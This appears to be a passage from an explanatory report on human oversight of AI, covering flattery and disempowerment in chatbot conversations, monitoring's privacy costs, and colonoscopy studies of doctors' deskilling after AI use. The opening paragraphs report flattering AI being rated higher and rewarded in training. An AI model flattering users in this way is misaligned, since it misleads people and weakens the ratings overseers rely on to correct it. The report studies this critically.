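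This happened in the flattery experiments, where participants rated the flattering AI's answers about 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers use such ratings in training, so an overseer in this position may reward the behaviour he should be correcting. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

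Adding an independent supervisor would be difficult, because anyone who watched conversations as they happened would have to read what people write about their marriages and illnesses, and those people would lose control over private information. The analysis of Claude's conversations avoided this by having AI models summarise patterns across many users, and a provider could monitor its product in the same way. That might lead to a better model later, but it wouldn't interrupt the user who was about to send the message. The provider also has mixed motives, because users return to an AI that flatters them.

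The AI Act's oversight duties do not normally cover such conversations. The studies of flattery and disempowerment measure the AI's effect, but none compares conversations with and without an independent human overseer, so they do not estimate how much autonomy an overseer would protect.

### Doctors who work with AI and then without it

Professionals have the formal power to override an AI, but they need skill to override it well. The best-known evidence that AI can erode that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after hospitals introduced the software. According to early figures in the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the share of these colonoscopies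 in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.1%.

That is a large drop, but the study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with AI, so changes in the patients, or in which patients were examined without AI, could explain part of the drop. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. A later commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution in interpreting the finding.

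A Norwegian trial came closer to testing it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
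|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this lasting gain disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors hadn't benefited from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to do worse without it.

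The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so improvement from ordinary practice over the months could have hidden some decline. In contrast to the Polish result, a smaller study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later examinations. On present evidence, AI may erode skill in some hospitals and not in others, and nobody knows which conditions make the difference.

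People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but still get where they want to go using satellite navigation. But a doctor who supervises an AI relies on her skill to disagree with it. If that skill fades, she still has the right to override the AI but will recognize fewer of the cases where she should.

The loss could also be hard to notice. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 patients have an adenoma and the AI misses 400 of them. Suppose the doctor notices everything the AI marks, and is as likely to find an adenoma it misses as she is to find any adenoma when working alone. She would find 284 of the 400 at the detection rate the Polish doctors had before AI, but only 221 at their later rate, so 63 more patients would go home with an undetected adenoma. Yet the total number found would fall only from 3,884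 to 3,821, or less than 2%, and the hospital might not notice until the software failed or an update made it miss more.

These studies measure what happens to doctors who work with AI. They do not test whether a particular form of oversight, such as having doctors record their own findings before the software shows its marks, protects their skill or independence. They also do not survey doctors on whether they feel less free.

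There is even less evidence on discretion. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment still acted on their own preferences when they had an AI, but that discretion did not benefit the applicants they were prejudiced against.

A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them do some examinations without AI, which would also show whether their skill was fading. But the patients in those examinations would lose the benefit of AI. When the less experienced Norwegian doctors first used the software, they found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred.
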